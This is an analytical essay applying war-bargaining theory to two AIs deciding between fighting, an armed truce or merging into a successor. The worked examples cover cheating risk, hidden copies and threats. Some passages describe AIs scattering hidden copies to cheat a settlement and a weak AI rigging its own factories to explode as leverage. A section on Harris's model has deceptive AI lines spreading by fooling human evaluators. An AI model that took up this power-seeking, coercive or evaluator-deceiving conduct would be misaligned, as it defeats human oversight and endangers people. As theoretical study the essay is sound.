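Fearon finds his remaining explanation, that the prize can't be divided, the least convincing of the three, because parties can usually add side payments, take turns or draw lots. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that a lottery with the same odds as the war would give both sides more than the war, since it destroys nothing. The real difficulty is getting the loser to accept the result, so the parties need joint control of the resources before they flip a coin between indivisible goals.

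### A 60/40 merger

Suppose two AIs, A and B, have been fighting and neither has won. If they continue until one destroys the other, A wins with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. The further fighting would destroy 30% of the resources they now hold between them, and the winner would take the rest. Both know these figures, and both value resources in proportion to their amount. A therefore expects 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 of today's total from fighting on, and B expects 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28.

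Both sides do better under a merger than under continued war if the merger devotes between 0.42 and 0.72 of the resources to A's goal. If each side values its goal in proportion to the resources spent on it, a successor that maximizes a weighted sum of the two goals would spend everything on one of them. The founders would therefore have to write the shares directly into the successor's program, or draw lots for all the resources with odds that match the shares.

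Suppose they agree on a 60/40 split, but each sees some chance, q, that the other will cheat it out of everything. A then expects 0.6 × (1 − q) from the deal, which is better than the 0.42 it expects from war as long as q is below 30%. B expects 0.4 × (1 − q), which is better than its 0.28 from war under the same condition. When the shares match the odds of winning, the limit on q equals the fraction the war would destroy.

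However, the AIs have another alternative. They could stop fighting, keep 60% and 40% of the resources, and guard against each other indefinitely. If this armed truce wastes only 10%, A keeps 0.54 and B keeps 0.36, and neither should accept more than a 10% chance of losing everything in a merger. Other divisions move the limits apart:

| A's share in the merger | Highest risk each accepts if the alternative is war | Highest risk each accepts if the alternative is a truce |
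|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | A 16%, B 44% | A refuses, B 28% |
| 0.57 | A 26%, B 35% | A 5%, B 16% |
| 0.60 | A 30%, B 30% | A 10%, B 10% |
| 0.70 | A 40%, B 7% | A 23%, B refuses |

An AI that distrusts its partner can therefore ask for a larger share as compensation, but the partner will then accept less risk.

The calculation assumes that an AI that cheats takes everything and that neither AI counts on being the one to cheat. It also depends on how the AIs value resources. If each values them by their square root, doubling its resources makes it only about 41% better off. The range of shares that both AIs prefer to war then widens to between 0.25 and 0.89, because war is a gamble and both now dislike risk. But a merger that might go wrong is also a gamble, while the truce is safe. At a 60/40 split, the highest risk of the merger going wrong that either would accept instead of a truce therefore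 falls from 10% to about 5%.

### What fighting reveals

War can settle a disagreement about strength. Suppose that before the war A thought it would win 80% of the time and B thought it would win 70% of the time. If war would destroy 30% of what they were dividing, A would have demanded at least 0.56 of the total and B at least 0.49, which add up to 1.05, more than the whole. If both then concluded from the fighting that A's chance was 60%, their minimum demands would fall to 0.42 and 0.28, which add up to 0.70, and a deal would become possible.

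Talks seem to do this less well. Fearon knew of no clear case in which leaders in a crisis lowered their estimate of their own chances of victory because the other side refused to back down. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, expects disagreements about strength to be especially common when AI is involved, since its capabilities are hard to measure and nobody has fought such a war. He is writing about war between AIs and humans, but two AIs that had never fought would have the same difficulty.

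AIs might be able to learn the same facts without fighting. B could claim a secret advantage, and the two could build a sealed inspector that checked the claim, reported only yes or no, and awarded B a larger share if the answer was yes. But A would still learn that the advantage existed, and might guess what it was. If A had prepared no defence because it suspected nothing, learning this could be enough to ruin the advantage.

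Civil wars suggest that a lack of information is often not the main obstacle to a settlement. Powell cites later work by Fearon, which found that after a few years both sides in an insurgency usually know each other's capabilities and resolve well. Yet of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 at least ten. Learning about an enemy can even make peace less likely. According to Powell, Britain went to war in 1939 after becoming more confident that no concession it was willing to make would satisfy Hitler.

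A war also reveals only the strength that the parties use. A might learn how many factories B can defend, but not how many copies of itself B has stored elsewhere or whether B would keep an agreement.

### When power is shifting

The truce in the example was worth 0.54 to A because the balance of power stayed the same. Suppose instead that B will rebuild much faster, so its chance of winning a later war will rise from 0.4 to 0.9. B could then demand 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, leaving A at most 0.37. Fighting now is worth 0.42 to A, so A attacks, even though both would prefer to keep the 60/40 division forever. B would gladly promise not to use its future strength, but it would have a strong incentive to break that promise once it was stronger.

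If both sides care about the future almost as much as the present, Powell shows that the declining side is sure to prefer war when

Δ × (1 − d) > d

where Δ is the rise in the other side's chance of winning and d is the fraction that war destroys. If war destroys 30%, Δ has to be more than about 43 percentage points. If war destroys only 10%, a rise of just over 11 points is enough.

The advantage of striking first can prevent a deal in the same way. Suppose A would win 80% of the time if it attacked first but only 35% if B did. A would need at least 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 to prefer peace to a surprise attack, and B would need 0.65 × 0.7 = 0.455. These add up to 1.015, slightly more than the total available. Fearon doubts that this temptation often causes wars between states by itself, but thinks it makes other disputes harder to settle. The advantage could be larger between AIs if one side could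 disable the other's computers in a single attack.

Rapid shifts in power seem likely for AIs. Goldstein points out that AI capabilities can jump as developers add data and computing power, and that an AI may improve itself. Wartime damage is another cause, because the side whose factories survived will recover sooner.

States have sometimes responded by giving up part of a gain. Fearon describes how European powers that won territory were expected to let their rivals make compensating gains, which reduced the temptation to attack them. A merger solves the problem more thoroughly, because after the handover neither founder has separate power that could grow. If a truce would soon break down, A's alternative to merging is war, and at 60/40 the risk it should accept rises back from 10% to 30%.

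The handover can shift power, though. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands, partly because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more. An AI that gave up its missile defences as the first step in a handover would face the same risk. Both sides can avoid this by giving everything to a successor that acts for the joint goal only after both have done so, provided the successor works as agreed.

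A truce can also take too many resources to maintain. President Eisenhower feared in 1953 that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely would push the United States into war or some form of dictatorship. If weapons and guards used up 35% of the resources in the example, A would keep 0.39 and B would keep 0.26, and both would do better by fighting.

### Hidden copies and damaged trust

War gives each AI a strong reason to scatter copies of itself, since a single copy in one building is easy to destroy. The copies that helped B survive the fighting could later help it cheat on the settlement.

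The damage depends on what a hidden copy can do. Suppose B holds back 5% of all the resources and the successor divides the remaining 95% in the agreed proportions. A's goal gets 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57 instead of 0.60, which A would still prefer to the 0.54 it expects from a truce. But suppose the hidden copy also has a 20% chance of seizing the successor and everything it controls. A's expected share then falls to 0.57 × 0.8 = 0.456, which is still better than war at 0.42 but worse than the truce. A could therefore tolerate a small theft much more easily than a small force capable of restarting the war.

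Finding every copy may be impossible, so the founders might do better to make the copies useless. They could put the successor's most important machines under heavy guard, change every password and key that either founder knew, and watch for large unexplained uses of electricity. The successor could do some of this after the handover.

The war also changes what each AI believes about the other. If B broke two ceasefires, A should raise its estimate of q. If B only used decoys and false radio signals, A has learned less, because both sides expect deception in battle and an AI that uses it there might still keep a treaty. But A has also learned how good B is at deception. If A can inspect B's code but can't fully understand it, A now has reason to think that B would succeed if it tried to cheat, even if B is no more willing to cheat than before.

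Suppose A's estimate of q rises from 8% to 15% during the war. A 60/40 merger is then worth 0.51 to A instead of 0.552, so A now prefers the truce, although it would have chosen the merger before the war.

### When the stronger side prefers absorption

In the example, B had a 40% chance of winning. Suppose instead that B has lost most of its forces, so that A would win 95% of the time and finishing the war would destroy only 5% of the resources. A now expects 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025 from fighting on. A merger at 95/5 would give A 0.95, but A would accept it only if the chance of being cheated were below 5%. If A put that chance at 10%, the merger would be worth 0.855, and A would do better to finish the war and absorb what was left of B.

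The effect usually runs in this direction. Goldstein notes that the losses from conflict shrink as the difference in power becomes extreme, and compares the extreme case to humans stepping on anthills. A merger then avoids less waste, while the risk of a hidden copy or a corrupted tool may stay the same. Absorption also has dangers, since B's copies might survive and would have no reason to stop fighting, but the victor does not have to let its enemy help design the new system.

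B's best protection might be its ability to do damage while losing. If B could still wreck 30% of the resources, A would expect only 0.95 × 0.7 = 0.665 from fighting on. B could then ask for up to about a third of the total, despite having only a 5% chance of winning. This gives a weak AI good reason to hide explosives in its own factories or threaten to erase what it knows. The threat also makes the merger harder to complete, because B would have to give it up before A handed over everything, and would then lose its bargaining power.

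Even without such a threat, A might give B's goal a small weight after winning, perhaps because it had promised to or because it wanted future enemies to surrender sooner. The second motive would disappear if A expected no future enemies.

### Which division is fair?

Even when both AIs agree on their relative strength and can verify a successor, they may disagree about how to divide what they save by avoiding war. In the original example, A would get 0.50 under equal shares and 0.60 if shares were proportional to each AI's chance of winning. If each AI got what it would expect from war plus half of the 0.30 that war would destroy, A would get 0.42 + 0.15 = 0.57.

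Both would gain from any of these divisions. But suppose A has bound itself to refuse less than 0.60, and B to refuse less than the 0.43 it would get under the last rule. Their demands add up to 1.03, which is 0.03 more than there is to divide, so they go back to war and destroy 0.30 of the resources.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* argues that more intelligence would not necessarily prevent conflict between AIs. An AI that always accepts bad offers encourages others to make them, so it may have good reason to commit to refusing them. It might also learn such a commitment in training or by imitating people. Two AIs trained separately could end up with incompatible ideas of fairness, and choosing between those ideas is another bargaining problem, because each favours one side.

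People differ in similar ways. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and both get nothing if the other player refuses. The Center on Long-Term Risk cites a study in which average offers ranged from 25% to 57% of the sum across fifteen small societies, compared with 42% to 48% in most groups of Western students. It also cites weaker evidence that people from different cultures cooperate less with one another, though distrust of strangers might explain that.

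It proposes that developers agree on compatible bargaining rules, or build one joint system, before their AIs are in conflict. Developers don't know then which rule will favour them, so they have less to argue about. After a war, A and B know exactly what each rule would give them, so the fighting that settled their disagreement about strength has made it harder to agree on a rule. They might still reason their way to a compromise, especially over a gap of 0.03, as long as neither has made an irreversible commitment.

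### Successors that design successors

A merger that survives the handover must also last through later redesigns. The successor will probably design a better AI to replace it, which will design another, and the founders can inspect only the first successor. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models how selection might affect such a series.

In the model, each AI designs its descendants, while humans decide how much computing power each gets. A redesign can change almost everything at once, unlike a typical mutation, and the process never returns to an earlier program. Long-run success depends on how fast an AI's whole line of descendants grows, so an AI that wins many resources may still lose out if it designs poor successors. Harris finds that later AIs need not be better at winning resources than earlier ones. Their ability does approach the best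 level they can reach if it has an upper limit and every AI has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy of itself.

If an AI can gain extra resources by deceiving its human evaluators, on top of those it would win by real ability, selection favours both ability and deception. Even a small advantage would be enough for deception to spread. Suppose a deceptive line starts with 1% of the computing power and grows 5% faster than the honest lines in each generation. It would have about 57% after 100 generations and more than 99% after 200.

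This could happen inside a merged AI if it tried out many new designs and gave more computing power to those that seemed most faithful to the 60/40 agreement. Designs that only looked faithful could then spread, even though both founders had been honest. Harris's model may not apply to a merger, because the evaluator would be an AI instead of a human and might be much harder to fool. The AIs in the model also don't communicate or change their designs in response to one another, so they can't conspire or expose each other's deceptions.

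Harris suggests allocating resources by objective tests, such as performance on a well-defined computing task, instead of by human judgement. Speed and accuracy are easier to score this way than loyalty to a compromise. The merged AI could also avoid the competition by making one new design at a time and installing exact copies of it everywhere, much as a body grows from a single cell.

Ordinary mistakes could still drop B's goal during a redesign. If each redesign had a 1% chance of doing so, the total risk to B would pass 10% at the eleventh redesign and 30% at the thirty-sixth. These are the limits at which B would have preferred a truce or a war in the original example, though B might mind a loss in the distant future less than an immediate one. Keeping the total risk below 10% over 1,000 redesigns would require a failure chance of about one in 9,500 or less at each. An AI with no rivals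 left could redesign itself rarely and spend years checking each new version, but one that still had rivals might not have the time.
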